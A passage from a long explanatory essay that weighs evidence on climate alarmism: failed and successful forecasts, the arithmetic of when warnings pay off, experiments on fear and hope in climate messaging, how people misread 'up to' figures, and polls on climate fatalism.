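Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to underestimate climate change. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, so they ask for more evidence before reporting a frightening result than a mild one. Their examples included sea level, which had been rising faster than the IPCC's central projections, and Arctic ice, which had been melting faster than models projected.

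The paper's sea level example has held up, because the IPCC's 2007 range for this century left out any acceleration in the ice sheets' flow, which scientists couldn't yet model. Its Arctic example has held up poorly. The paper came out just after the record low of 2012, and the sea ice has shown no clear trend since 2007. Some of the newest climate models also warm too fast, which doesn't suggest excessive caution.

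The journalist Eugene Linden took the argument further in a 2019 *New York Times* piece headlined "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong". Scientists who reviewed it for Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found that he had misrepresented what researchers knew at various times and ignored many accurate projections. Scientists have probably understated some changes, especially in ice sheets, but the evidence that they generally do so is weak.

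Brysse's examples and Defant's list share a flaw that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes will discredit skilful forecasters. Suppose that 10 of 100 towns will flood. One forecaster says that every town will flood, and another gives each town a 10% chance. Someone who looks only at the 10 flooded towns will prefer the first forecaster, while someone who looks only at the 90 dry ones will prefer a third, who said that no town would flood.

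Brysse and her colleagues picked changes that had turned out worse than expected, while Defant picked disasters that hadn't happened. Defant replies that an article about economists' worst predictions doesn't need to include their good ones, which is true as long as nobody uses the article to judge how reliable economists are.

Failed reassurances are as easy to find as failed forecasts of catastrophe. In 2005 two Russian solar physicists bet the British climate scientist James Annan $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be cooler than 1998–2003, but the later period was warmer.

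Failed forecasts count against the people who made them and anyone using the same method, so it is fair to criticise the future King Charles for his. *A Short History Of Climate Alarm*, published by Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against net zero policies, records him giving the world 96 months in July 2009, 35 years in July 2015 and 18 months in July 2019. The first deadline ran out in 2017 and the last in early 2021. A listener can reasonably ignore the King's next deadline, but the IPCC's estimate of warming in 2050 doesn't depend on his forecasts.

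### The smoke alarm

Robert Bernstein, who says he first raised the alarm about the climate in 1981, answered Defant in November. In *A Skeptic’s Response to Marc Defant’s Call for Us to Be Skeptical*, Bernstein (2026) argues that warnings aren't predictions. He writes that someone who pulls a fire alarm is trying to save the building, not predicting that it will burn.

Two days later, in *Evidence and the Trade-offs of Environmental Policy*, Defant (2026) asked about someone who keeps pulling the alarm when there is no fire. He wrote that the question is surely whether the alarm was justified.

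Simple arithmetic shows when it is. Suppose a missed disaster costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and a warning in time prevents the whole loss. If the chance of disaster is p, staying silent costs 20 × p on average. Warning costs 1 × (1 − p), because the effort is wasted only when no disaster was coming. Warning is the better choice when:

20 × p > 1 − p

p > 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 4.8%

It makes sense to warn of a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening, even though about 19 out of 20 such warnings will be false alarms.

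The next table compares three people who each face 100 separate threats. Every threat has a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, and 10 of them do. The accuracy penalty, a standard way to score forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a disaster, 0 for none), added up over all 100 threats.

| | Accuracy penalty | Cost of false alarms and missed disasters |
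|---|---|---|
| Says 10% each time, and warns | 9 | 90 |
| Says 0% each time, and stays silent | 10 | 200 |
| Says 100% each time, and warns | 90 | 90 |

The person who always says no is nearly as accurate as the careful one but does more than twice the damage, so a run of false alarms is a poor reason to stop listening. This also answers part of Defant's question, because a good warner would produce 90 false alarms out of 100 here. If all 100 had been false, he would be right to suspect the warner, since a good warner would get that result by chance only about three times in 100,000.

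The third person is ten times less accurate than the first, which looks harmless in the last column only because both gave the same low-cost warning. People who believe a disaster is certain will accept much costlier responses. If the response costs 5 instead of 1, it is worth making only when the chance of disaster is above 20%. At 10% it does more harm than good, because 90 false alarms cost 450 while 10 missed disasters cost 200. The public can work this out if a forecaster says 10%, but not from Ehrlich's opening page, with its talk of certain famine and compulsion.

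Defant is therefore right about Ehrlich, whose forecast was, as he says, specific and testable, and Bernstein is right about most climate science, which gives ranges and probabilities. Bernstein is also right that a tipping point in 2035 would be when disaster became unavoidable, and that the harm would come later. He fairly points out that the damage from warming lasts, whereas the air clears soon after people stop polluting it. This makes it worse to fail to warn of a disaster, so a warning is worthwhile at a lower probability.

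Defant is also less sceptical of reassuring claims than of alarming ones. His first article presents the views of Antero Ollila, who attributes most of the recent warming to natural causes and only a small part of the carbon dioxide in the air to people. But the land and oceans absorb about half of what people emit, so they can't be the source of the rise in carbon dioxide.

### Warnings that prevent the disaster

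Some forecasts fail because people act on them. Defant accepts this and credits environmental warnings with helping bring about America's Clean Air Act. He asks readers to distinguish disasters that people prevented from disasters that were never likely.

The ozone layer is the clearest case of a predicted catastrophe being prevented. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists warned that CFCs would destroy the layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. CFC levels in the air peaked and then fell, and the layer is slowly recovering. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that without the agreement the world would have been about 2.5°C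 hotter by 2100. Hansen's 1988 forecast overestimated warming partly because the agreement reduced CFCs.

The claim of prevention is believable because scientists said what would happen if people kept using CFCs, people stopped using them, and instruments recorded the result.

Ehrlich's forecast cannot be defended as a warning meant to prevent famine, because he said that famine would come whatever anyone did. Nor did his warning prompt the remedy. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already growing the new wheat, and India brought in a record harvest in the spring of 1968, as the book went on sale. McPherson's forecast of extinction by 2026 cannot be defended as a preventive warning either, because he also presented the outcome as certain.

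Climate warnings fall somewhere in between. Scientists state the condition their forecasts depend on, and the measurements exist, but governments have only partly acted. The dispute over Hausfather's 0.7°C is about how much warming they have prevented.

### Forecasts that nobody could confirm

If anyone is alive to check a forecast of human extinction, the forecast was false. This is true whether the danger was tiny or enormous, so counting failed forecasts can't show how great the danger was.

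It might seem that survival proves nothing about such risks. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and finds himself alive. He could never have observed the other result, but he would still be sensible to conclude that they had meant to miss. If Leslie is right, survival is evidence, though how strong it is depends on the risk someone had claimed:

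| Claimed chance of extinction each year | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Fifty years of human survival all but refute the first claim, but people would quite likely still be here if either of the other two were true. McPherson claimed that human extinction was nearly certain by a given date, and survival past that date refutes this completely. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is far too small for the past half-century to test. The planet also warmed by less than 1.5°C in those years, so they provide little evidence about the dangers at 3 or 4°C.

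If most climate forecasts came true, people would survive to confirm them. Even if warming killed a quarter of humanity, which is Kemp's threshold for a global catastrophe, about 6 billion people would be left.

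## How people respond to alarming messages: the experiments

A warning can make people give up even if it is accurate, and might spur them to act even if it is exaggerated. Jim Skea says that constantly telling people they are doomed paralyses them, while Jem Bendell says that despair often comes before change. Psychologists test such claims by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups, so that any large difference between the groups should come from the message. They compare what the groups believe, what they say they will do and, much more rarely, what they do.

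### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by stressing a threat. The main theory of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the American communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. It holds that people make two judgements when they see or hear a frightening message.

People first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* gives the example of the pandemic, when people asked themselves how likely they were to catch the virus and how much it would harm them. If the threat seems minor, they stop there. Otherwise, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

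| How people judge the message | What the theory predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | They ignore it | "Warming is bad for polar bears" |
| High threat, high efficacy | They act against the danger ("danger control") | "Floods threaten this town, and a barrier we can afford would stop them" |
| High threat, low efficacy | They try to get rid of the fear instead ("fear control") | "Floods will destroy this town, and nothing can stop them" |

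Fear control can mean avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. In the third row, the frightened townspeople do no more about the floods than people who were never worried.

The theory comes from research on health, and climate change is a harder case. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit. The average person causes about 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and stopping all of them for a year would prevent:

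5 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.000000000002°C

People who think their own emissions make no noticeable difference are right, so climate campaigners have to appeal to *collective* efficacy, the belief that many people acting together can reduce the threat. To believe this, a frightened person has to trust strangers and governments as well as themselves.

### What health researchers found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of fear appeals, combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who has seen a fear appeal will score higher than one who has not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

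In their review, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work less well when they don't tell people what they can do. The data did not support the stronger claim that such messages backfire, and the reviewers found no circumstances in which any fear appeals did.

Other reviewers interpret the evidence differently. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could respond effectively, but that fear appeals also produced avoidance and resentment. *Appeals* (2022), an encyclopedia entry, concludes from similar reviews that fear works only when people feel able to act. Tannenbaum and colleagues themselves cite one earlier review that found no effect and another that found harmful effects.

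Part of the disagreement may come from what "low efficacy" means. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguish messages that leave out efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it. A poster that shows a diseased lung without mentioning quitting leaves efficacy out, while "It's too late to stop climate change" casts doubt on it. Nearly all doomist messages cast doubt on efficacy, so evidence that leaving it out does no harm is of little use in judging them.

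There are other reasons to be careful about applying the health results to the climate. Fear appeals worked better when they asked for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for something they must keep doing. Eating less meat or driving less has to continue for years. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether people felt afraid, so in most of them nobody knows whether fear persuaded people.

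Behaviour is also harder to shift than attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared two flipcharts, one with a fear appeal and one without, and found no difference in how many people had a tetanus jab.

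### Eleven messages in 63 countries

The biggest experiment on climate messages compared gloomy messaging directly with other approaches. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, chose eleven short messages and exercises proposed by researchers around the world. Between July 2022 and July 2023 they tested these on 59,440 people in 63 countries, mostly recruited through online survey companies. Each person got one of the eleven or, in the control group, a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*, with about 5,000 people in each group.

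The gloomy message said that climate change is happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone worrying about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Its wording closely follows the opening of David Wallace-Wells's well-known 2017 article "The Uninhabitable Earth", which scientists had criticised for exaggeration. This part of the experiment therefore comes close to testing how that article affects its readers.

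One of the other messages told people that 99% of climate scientists agree, one described disasters in the reader's own region to make the threat feel closer, and one appealed to patriotism. Another asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult.

The researchers then measured four things:

- Belief in climate change, as the average of four ratings from 0 to 100
- Support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and more public transport, on the same scale
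- Willingness to share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy
- Effort, through a dull task in which people searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

| Measure | Average | Best message | Gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 85.7 out of 100 | Making the threat feel closer, +2.3 | No drop overall |
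| Policy support | 72.2 out of 100 | Letter to a child, +2.6 | No drop overall, but a drop among people with weak or moderate belief |
| Willing to share | 56.9% | The gloomy message, +12.1% | Best of the eleven |
| Pages finished | 5.2 out of 8 | None beat the control group | Fewer pages |

These effects are small. The best message on policy moved the average from about 72 to 75 out of 100, right after people had read it, and most of the others did less. Sharing was the exception, but it was also the easiest thing the researchers asked for, and they recorded only whether people said they were willing. (A third of the sample didn't use social media, so the researchers left them out of this measure.)

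A frightened reader might therefore tell others about the problem and then do less about it. That result fits the theory of fear control, but participants may instead have run short of time. The messages that reduced effort on the tree task also took the longest to complete, and the task came last. Someone who has set aside 15 minutes for a survey and spent five of them on an exercise has less time left to search through numbers.

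The gloomy message reduced effort, but so did the letter to a child, the message that made the threat feel closer, and a cheerful invitation to work together. This supports the more mundane explanation, because despair should not have caused a drop after the invitation. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages now appeared to increase tree planting. But they made this adjustment after seeing the results, and people who take longer over a survey may differ in other ways, so the adjusted results are not conclusive.

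Feelings of futility may still have played some part, and they would have had some basis. The participants earned 333,333 trees. When fully grown, these should absorb about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, as much as the world emits in about seven seconds.

### Who counts as a sceptic

The gloomy message also lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate (0 to about 65 on the scale). This is the study's best evidence that alarm can backfire, but it has two complications.

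The researchers didn't ask people about their beliefs before showing them the message. They estimated each person's starting point by subtracting the message's apparent effect from the answer given afterwards. The effects are small, so the correction is small too, but the result depends on a statistical model as well as on random assignment.

The word "sceptic" also covers more people here than usual. Only one of the four statements in the belief score was about whether people cause climate change. The others were that it is a global emergency, that it seriously threatens humanity, and that action is necessary to avoid a global catastrophe. Someone who gave 100 to the first statement and 0 to the rest would score 25, and the researchers counted anyone below 35 as a sceptic. Mike Hulme, who accepts the science but dislikes the language of emergency, would lose a lot of points on this scale.

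So some of the people who turned against climate policy after the gloomy message may already have accepted that humans are warming the planet but objected to the kind of claim the message made.

The effects of the messages also varied between the 63 countries. Telling people about the scientific consensus, for instance, raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. Vlasceanu and colleagues offer an online tool for looking up which message works best for which group. However, with 11 messages, 63 countries and 4 measures, there are 2,772 combinations, and about 139 of them would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance even if no message had any effect anywhere.

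In a separate study, researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict the experiment's American results. The academics predicted the results on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted the tree-planting results accurately when compared with simple rules of thumb such as "nothing will work".

These results cover the few minutes after a single message, but people hear about the climate for years, from friends, politicians and newspapers they chose. A small effect might build up with repetition or fade by the next morning, and the tournament's results can't show which.

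### Dire messages and people who resist them

The idea that alarm makes some people less likely to believe in climate change goes back to two small experiments from 2011. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the cause was just-world belief, the conviction that people generally get what they deserve. A forecast that warming will ruin the lives of innocent children contradicts this conviction, and one way to resolve the contradiction is to doubt the forecast.

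In the first experiment, 97 students read a news article about global warming that ended by describing either terrible consequences or ways technology might solve the problem. The dire ending made students who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical about warming, while the hopeful ending did not. In the second, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world was just or unjust, and then watched alarming videos about warming. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

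This work does not prove that gloom backfires, although journalists and campaigners have often cited it as proof. With 45 people split into two groups, an effect would have to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to count as significant, which is twice the average effect of fear appeals in health. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it, because a smaller, more accurate estimate would not have been significant.

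The tournament didn't measure just-world belief, so it was not a replication of Feinberg and Willer's study. But the gloomy message didn't lower average belief in climate change in a group of about 5,000, as it should have if dire messages commonly made people doubt the science. Feinberg and Willer's effect could still be real for a minority of people who strongly believe that life is fair.

A second reason that alarm might backfire is reactance, the resentment people feel when they think someone is pushing them, which can lead them to do the opposite. Eugene Chan and Jiaying Lin (2022) found that overemphasising the threat of climate change increased reactance among Republicans and reduced their intentions to help the climate, according to the summary in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026). As in the tournament's result for people with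 low belief, the message put off people who were unlikely to agree with it at the start.

Stronger words don't seem to help much either. Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart (2021) gave Americans climate news that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term had little effect on readers' emotions or their support for policy, but "climate emergency" made the news seem less credible. Editors may have good reasons to think the stronger terms are accurate, but these results suggest that the words alone won't persuade readers.

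### Warning people about "climate doom"

O'Boyle and colleagues tested whether people could learn to recognise and resist doom-laden messages, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

The experiment involved 521 British adults, with quotas for age, sex and party. About half watched a short video explaining how headlines play on emotions, with examples such as changing "climate crisis" to "climate apocalypse". The others watched a video about drawing. Everyone then scrolled through an imitation social media feed of 12 headlines, with four about climate doom, four on ordinary climate news and four on other subjects. Finally, they rated how manipulative each climate headline was, from 1 to 7, and said how often they intended to act to reduce their own emissions.

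| Average rating | Drawing video | Warning video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary climate headlines, how manipulative (1–7) | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Doom headlines, how manipulative (1–7) | 4.40 | 5.34 |
| Intentions to help the climate (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.32 |

The warning widened the gap between the two kinds of headline from about 1.1 points to 2.0, an effect of 0.68 standard deviations. This is much larger than any effect on belief or policy in the tournament, partly because the researchers measured the skill they had just taught. The result is still useful because the video did not make people more suspicious of ordinary climate news. Viewers also disliked and flagged the doom headlines more often, and there is weak evidence that they shared them slightly less.

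Political differences remained in both groups. Among those who saw the drawing video, right-leaning people rated ordinary climate headlines 4.00 for manipulation, almost the same as the 3.99 left-leaning people gave the doom headlines. A headline that left-leaning readers consider normal may therefore strike right-leaning readers as doom.

The stronger claim is that doom messages weaken people's intention to act. O'Boyle and colleagues found that people's intention to act was 0.13 points lower for each extra point of manipulation they perceived in doom headlines. They write that the spread of doom in the media "could thus negatively impact climate action".

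The experiment can't show this, because everyone saw the doom headlines. The researchers assigned the video at random, but they measured how manipulative people found the headlines rather than varying it. A person who cares little about the climate may both distrust the headlines and have no plans to cut emissions, without either causing the other.

Their own numbers allow a rough test. The warning video raised the perceived manipulation of doom headlines by 0.94 points. If perceived manipulation itself lowered intentions, the video should have lowered them by:

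0.94 × 0.13 ≈ 0.12 points

Intentions were instead 0.04 points higher in that group. With about 260 people in each group, chance would rarely turn a true fall of 0.12 into a measured rise. The video might have raised intentions in some other way, cancelling out the fall, but the simpler explanation is that the correlation reflects what people thought before watching it.

Another limit of the measure is that people rated whether a headline was manipulative, not whether it was true. An accurate headline about a small chance of mass death could still feel manipulative to someone who has just learned to be wary of frightening words. Kemp and his co-authors would want people to see such a headline.

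### Hopeful messages can fail too

Hopeful messages have not done better in experiments. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, ran a similar tournament with 7,624 American adults, testing 17 messages or exercises against a control group given none of them. Michael Mann, who worries about doomism, was one of the researchers.

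In one set of exercises, people imagined and wrote about either a bad future that would come if the world failed to act or a good one that action would bring. They pictured it happening to themselves or to a fictional character. Each version had about 375 participants.

Imagining a bad future for themselves raised people's intentions to act more than any of the other 16 exercises. It also made them angrier, more afraid and more aware of the risk. Imagining a bad future for somebody else raised intentions a little less. Neither exercise in imagining a good future was among the six that raised intentions.

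Fear alone may not explain this result, because the bad future in the exercise was one that people could still prevent. That gave the exercise an element of efficacy that the gloomy message in the 63-country study lacked. Participants also imagined the future themselves, which may have more effect than reading someone else's description.

Other results don't fit the theory of threat and efficacy well. Telling people how much various actions reduce emissions, or how large their own carbon footprint was, convinced them that such actions mattered but didn't make them intend to do more. This is evidence that the footprint calculators environmental agencies often promote don't work, at least by themselves. Conversely, the exercise that raised intentions most did not change how effective people thought the actions were. The two kinds of exercise that most raised people's confidence in their *own*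 ability, writing a letter to a child and listing personal benefits of greener habits, did raise intentions.

Sinclair and colleagues measured only intentions, which are easy to state. Someone who has spent several minutes imagining a burning city may feel obliged to promise to eat less beef, but won't necessarily do it. In the 63-country study, a similar exercise, a letter to a child, raised policy support but reduced effort on the tree task.

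In the 63-country study, the hopeful messages had mixed effects. A text about successful collective action, including the recovery of the ozone layer, raised belief and policy support among people in the middle of the belief scale. Telling people that most of their compatriots were concerned about the climate had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. An invitation to work together reduced willingness to share by up to 12% among the people who believed least in climate change.

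Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) told some Americans that growth in carbon emissions had recently slowed, and others that emissions were still a serious problem. The optimistic message motivated people less, apparently because it made the risk seem smaller and less upsetting. That is a problem for Katharine Hayhoe's approach of presenting the fall in projected warming as an achievement. She wants listeners to conclude that action works, but some may conclude that others have the problem under control.

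The experiments give no reason to expect hope to be reliably better than fear at getting people to act. In Sinclair's exercises, a frightening future that people could still avoid did better than a pleasant one. Hayhoe's account could still be right, and a communicator who believes it should probably keep saying it.

### How people hear "up to 5°C"

How alarmed people are depends on what they understand as well as how they feel about it. A reader who is told that the world could warm by up to 5°C may come away with a false belief, even though the statement is true.

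*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments, in Norwegian and English, in which people looked at graphs and statements about future warming and sea level. People used "can" for the highest values on the graph, however unlikely, but believed that an outcome that "can" happen has a substantial chance of happening. The same was true of "could", "may" and "possible".

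*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which a test showed that laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. When asked how long a battery *can* last, people chose 3.5 hours, though as few as 5 to 10% of the batteries lasted that long. Yet when other people are asked what "possible" means as a number, their average answer is around 50%.

Juanchich and Sirota, in *How much will the sea level rise?*, showed people a range of sea level projections and asked them to complete sentences such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise … inches". In four experiments, 59% of the choices were extreme values, and people overestimated how likely those values were. Those who believed strongly in climate change were no more likely to choose extremes than those who didn't. So scientists and journalists may say "could reach" about the top of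 a range without meaning to alarm anyone, because people ordinarily use the words that way.

On the medium path, 5% of Hausfather's model runs exceed 3.9°C of warming by 2100. A scientist can fairly say that warming "could reach 3.9°C", but if listeners take "could" to mean a chance of about 50%, they will overestimate the likelihood tenfold.

For 5°C the gap is wider still. A lognormal curve fitted to Hausfather's results, as in the earlier calculation for 4°C, gives these chances of passing 5°C by 2100:

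| Scenario | Middle result | Chance of passing 5°C by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| High (governments roll back policy) | 3.3°C | About 1% |
| Medium (current policies continue) | 2.9°C | About 0.1% |

"Up to 5°C" is literally true of both.

The words "up to" do surprisingly little to stop people from treating a maximum as typical. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, tested an advertisement for savings on heating and cooling bills with and without those words. In both cases, about 40% of people expected to save 45 to 50% on average, according to InfoLawGroup's *What’s Up with Up To Claims?* (2013). The test was about shoppers, but nothing suggests that readers of climate news are more careful.

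Researchers on climate communication make the same mistake. One of the eleven messages in the 63-country study told people that the average temperature could rise by "up to 6.5°C" by 2100 if nothing changed. Even under SSP5-8.5, the old top scenario, the same method gives only about a 3% chance of that much warming, and on the medium path the chance is a few in a million. The message, which also asked people to write themselves a letter from the future, raised belief in climate change among people who had doubted it. Nobody can tell how much of that increase was due to the figure. But if the figure did help, the experiment counted spreading a badly misleading number as a success.

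People also misread the phrases scientists use for probability. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for a chance below 10% and "very likely" for one above 90%. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a study by David Budescu and colleagues in which ordinary people in 24 countries read sentences from an IPCC report. The readers took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This makes remote disasters sound more probable than they are and well-established findings sound less certain, so a reader could worry too much about collapse and be too doubtful that people cause warming.

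Exaggeration may also cost the speaker some trust. Teigen cites research in which people seemed to trust climate predictions that gave only the worst case less than predictions that gave the whole range. The range has its own trap, because people often assume that every value inside it is equally likely. Someone who reads "2.2 to 3.9°C" in this way would put the chance of more than 3.5°C at:

(3.9 − 3.5) ÷ (3.9 − 2.2) ≈ 24%

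The fitted curve gives about 15%.

No rewording has fixed all of this. Juanchich and Sirota found that putting a number next to the phrase made people less likely to choose extremes when the probability was low or medium, but didn't consistently correct their sense of how likely those extremes were. Another pair of researchers found that people were more convinced by a forecast with a fixed temperature and an uncertain date, such as "warming will reach 2°C between these two years", than by one with a range of temperatures for a fixed date. *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?* reports two failed attempts to repeat that result.

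Juanchich and Sirota advise forecasters to say whether a figure is a minimum or a maximum, and to give a probability that matches how often it occurs in the projections. For the medium path, a forecaster would say that warming by 2100 will probably be around 2.9°C if current policies continue, with a 1 in 20 chance of more than 3.9°C, though this is too long for most headlines.

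## How many people think it is too late, and what they do

Most people do not think it is too late to act on climate change. In US polls, the share who do ranges from 9 to 21%, and much of that spread comes from how pollsters ask the question.

### Too late for what?

Pollsters have asked Americans a version of the question in four recent surveys. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) covered 31 countries and included 1,001 Americans. Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind*, which usually runs twice a year, last reported answers to the question in May 2025, from 1,040 people. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* covers 1,126 people. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) had 3,524 respondents, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans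 Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

| Poll | Date | Statement or answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | January–February 2026 | "Climate change is beyond our control – it's too late to do anything about it" | 21% |
| Yale and George Mason University | May 2025 | "It's already too late to do anything about global warming" | 16% |
| YouGov | December 2025 | It is already too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% |
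| Pew Research Center | March 2026 | Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | 62% |

The Ipsos statement combines two claims. Someone who thinks the Sun drives the climate could agree that the climate is beyond our control without despairing.

YouGov's share is lower than Yale's, though it should be higher, because anyone who thinks nothing can be done should also think the worst is unavoidable. The question format probably explains this. Ipsos and Yale asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. YouGov asked people to choose between several views, and 40% chose the view that the world can still avoid the worst effects with a drastic change of course.

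Pew asked Americans whether governments will do enough about climate change, not whether doing enough is still physically possible. Most doubt that governments will, as does the novelist Jonathan Franzen, and the share who doubt it has risen by nine points since 2022. Far fewer think that action would be useless.

The share of people in Yale's surveys who think it is too late has barely changed in years. PBS NOVA's *A Record Number of Americans Understand That Global Warming Is Happening* reports that 86% did not think so in December 2018, which leaves 14%. The share was 17% in April 2022, 14% in December 2022 and 13% in October 2023. In 2025 it was 16%, including 3% who agreed strongly, but each number has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise may be noise.

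Feeling hopeless is much more common than thinking it is too late. In November 2025, 40% of Americans told Yale and George Mason University that they felt hopeless when they thought about global warming, up six points in half a year. A quarter of the people in YouGov's poll thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction, though only 9% said it was too late to avoid the worst. So at least 16% thought extinction was likely but did not say it was too late. Some of them may think people could prevent extinction but won't, and others probably never compared their two answers.

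Of the 23,704 adults Ipsos surveyed in 31 countries, 25% agreed that it is too late and 48% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 17% in Britain and Canada to 62% in India, and India and Japan were the only countries where more people agreed than disagreed. An Ipsos analyst told Swissinfo (2026) that there had been a "worrying rise in climate fatalism" in Switzerland, where 29% agreed.

Question format affects the results in Europe too. Euronews' *As COP30 continues, what are European citizens' views on climate change* (2025) reports on a YouGov poll of more than 8,700 people in late 2025. In Britain, Denmark, France, Germany and Italy, 14 to 19% of people thought it was too late to avoid the worst of climate change, but only 8% did in Spain. Spain's share on the Ipsos statement was 23%.

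### Compared with those who deny the problem

The newest edition of the Yale survey (Leiserowitz, Kotcher et al., 2026) found that 16% of Americans say global warming is not happening, the same share that thought it was too late a year earlier. A larger share, 27%, think warming is mostly natural, which is some evidence against the view that doomism is the main obstacle. In the six European countries YouGov surveyed, 1 to 5% said that the climate isn't changing and 14 to 22% said that people aren't the cause. Together, these two groups slightly outnumber the people who think it is too late.

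Fatalists and sceptics may overlap. A person who thinks that warming is natural can conclude that it is too late to do anything about it, and a pollster would count that person as both.

Dismissing the danger of climate change is different from denying its cause. In Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats*, a median of 9% across 25 countries said climate change is no threat to their country, and a median of 24% called it a minor threat.

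### "Humanity is doomed"

The best-known figure for fatalism comes from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries from Finland to Nigeria. Three-quarters said the future was frightening. VICE took its headline, *Fifty-six percent of young people think humanity is doomed*, from the most quoted result.

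The participants came from online panels that anyone can join, run by the market research company Kantar. Hickman and colleagues set quotas for age, gender and region and weighted the results to match each country's population. Kantar didn't reveal the topic in its invitation, so the survey should not have attracted only the worried. But of the 15,543 people who began it, 10,000 finished, and people who cared little about the climate may have been more likely to drop out. Even if everyone who dropped out had rejected the statement, the share who accepted it would still be 36%.

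Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that the combined figure does not represent the world, because Finland counts as much as India. Avaaz, an online campaigning group, paid for the survey and arranged the data collection but had no part in the analysis.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Hickman, Marks and colleagues give the exact text in *Poll Questions*: "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" People could answer yes, no or prefer not to say to seven thoughts, all negative, the second of which was "Humanity is doomed". Someone who has had that thought on a bad night could truthfully say yes without believing it, and the question doesn't say what "doomed" means or by when.

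Age can't explain much of the gap between 56% and the 9% and 16% found in other polls. In YouGov's American survey, the share who expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetime was only 11 points higher among adults under 30 than among older people (56% compared with 45%).

The data scientist Hannah Ritchie, in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, saw the survey as a reason to tell young people a different story. Hickman and colleagues blamed governments, because the most distressed young people also tended to think governments were failing them. Jessica Weinkle, in *Behind the rise of climate anxiety in children and young people*, is sarcastic about that inference. Her objection is fair, since the survey found only a correlation. Governments' failures may distress young people, but distress may also lead them to judge governments more harshly.

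The survey is good evidence that climate change gives many young people dark thoughts, but poor evidence that most of them have given up.

### Do people who despair do less?

Pessimism about politics does not seem to have stopped Democrats from wanting action on climate change. Pew found that the share of them who think countries won't do enough rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026, but 87% want the US government to do more. Only 31% of Republicans, who are much less worried, want the same.

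A British project followed people as they became more pessimistic. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* (Ainscough, Lewis and Farrow, 2024) describes a citizens' panel of 41 people that the researchers ran from September 2021 to January 2022, around the UN climate summit in Glasgow. In each of four rounds, the members spent five days on online tasks and then a full day questioning experts and debating how Britain could reach net zero by 2050.

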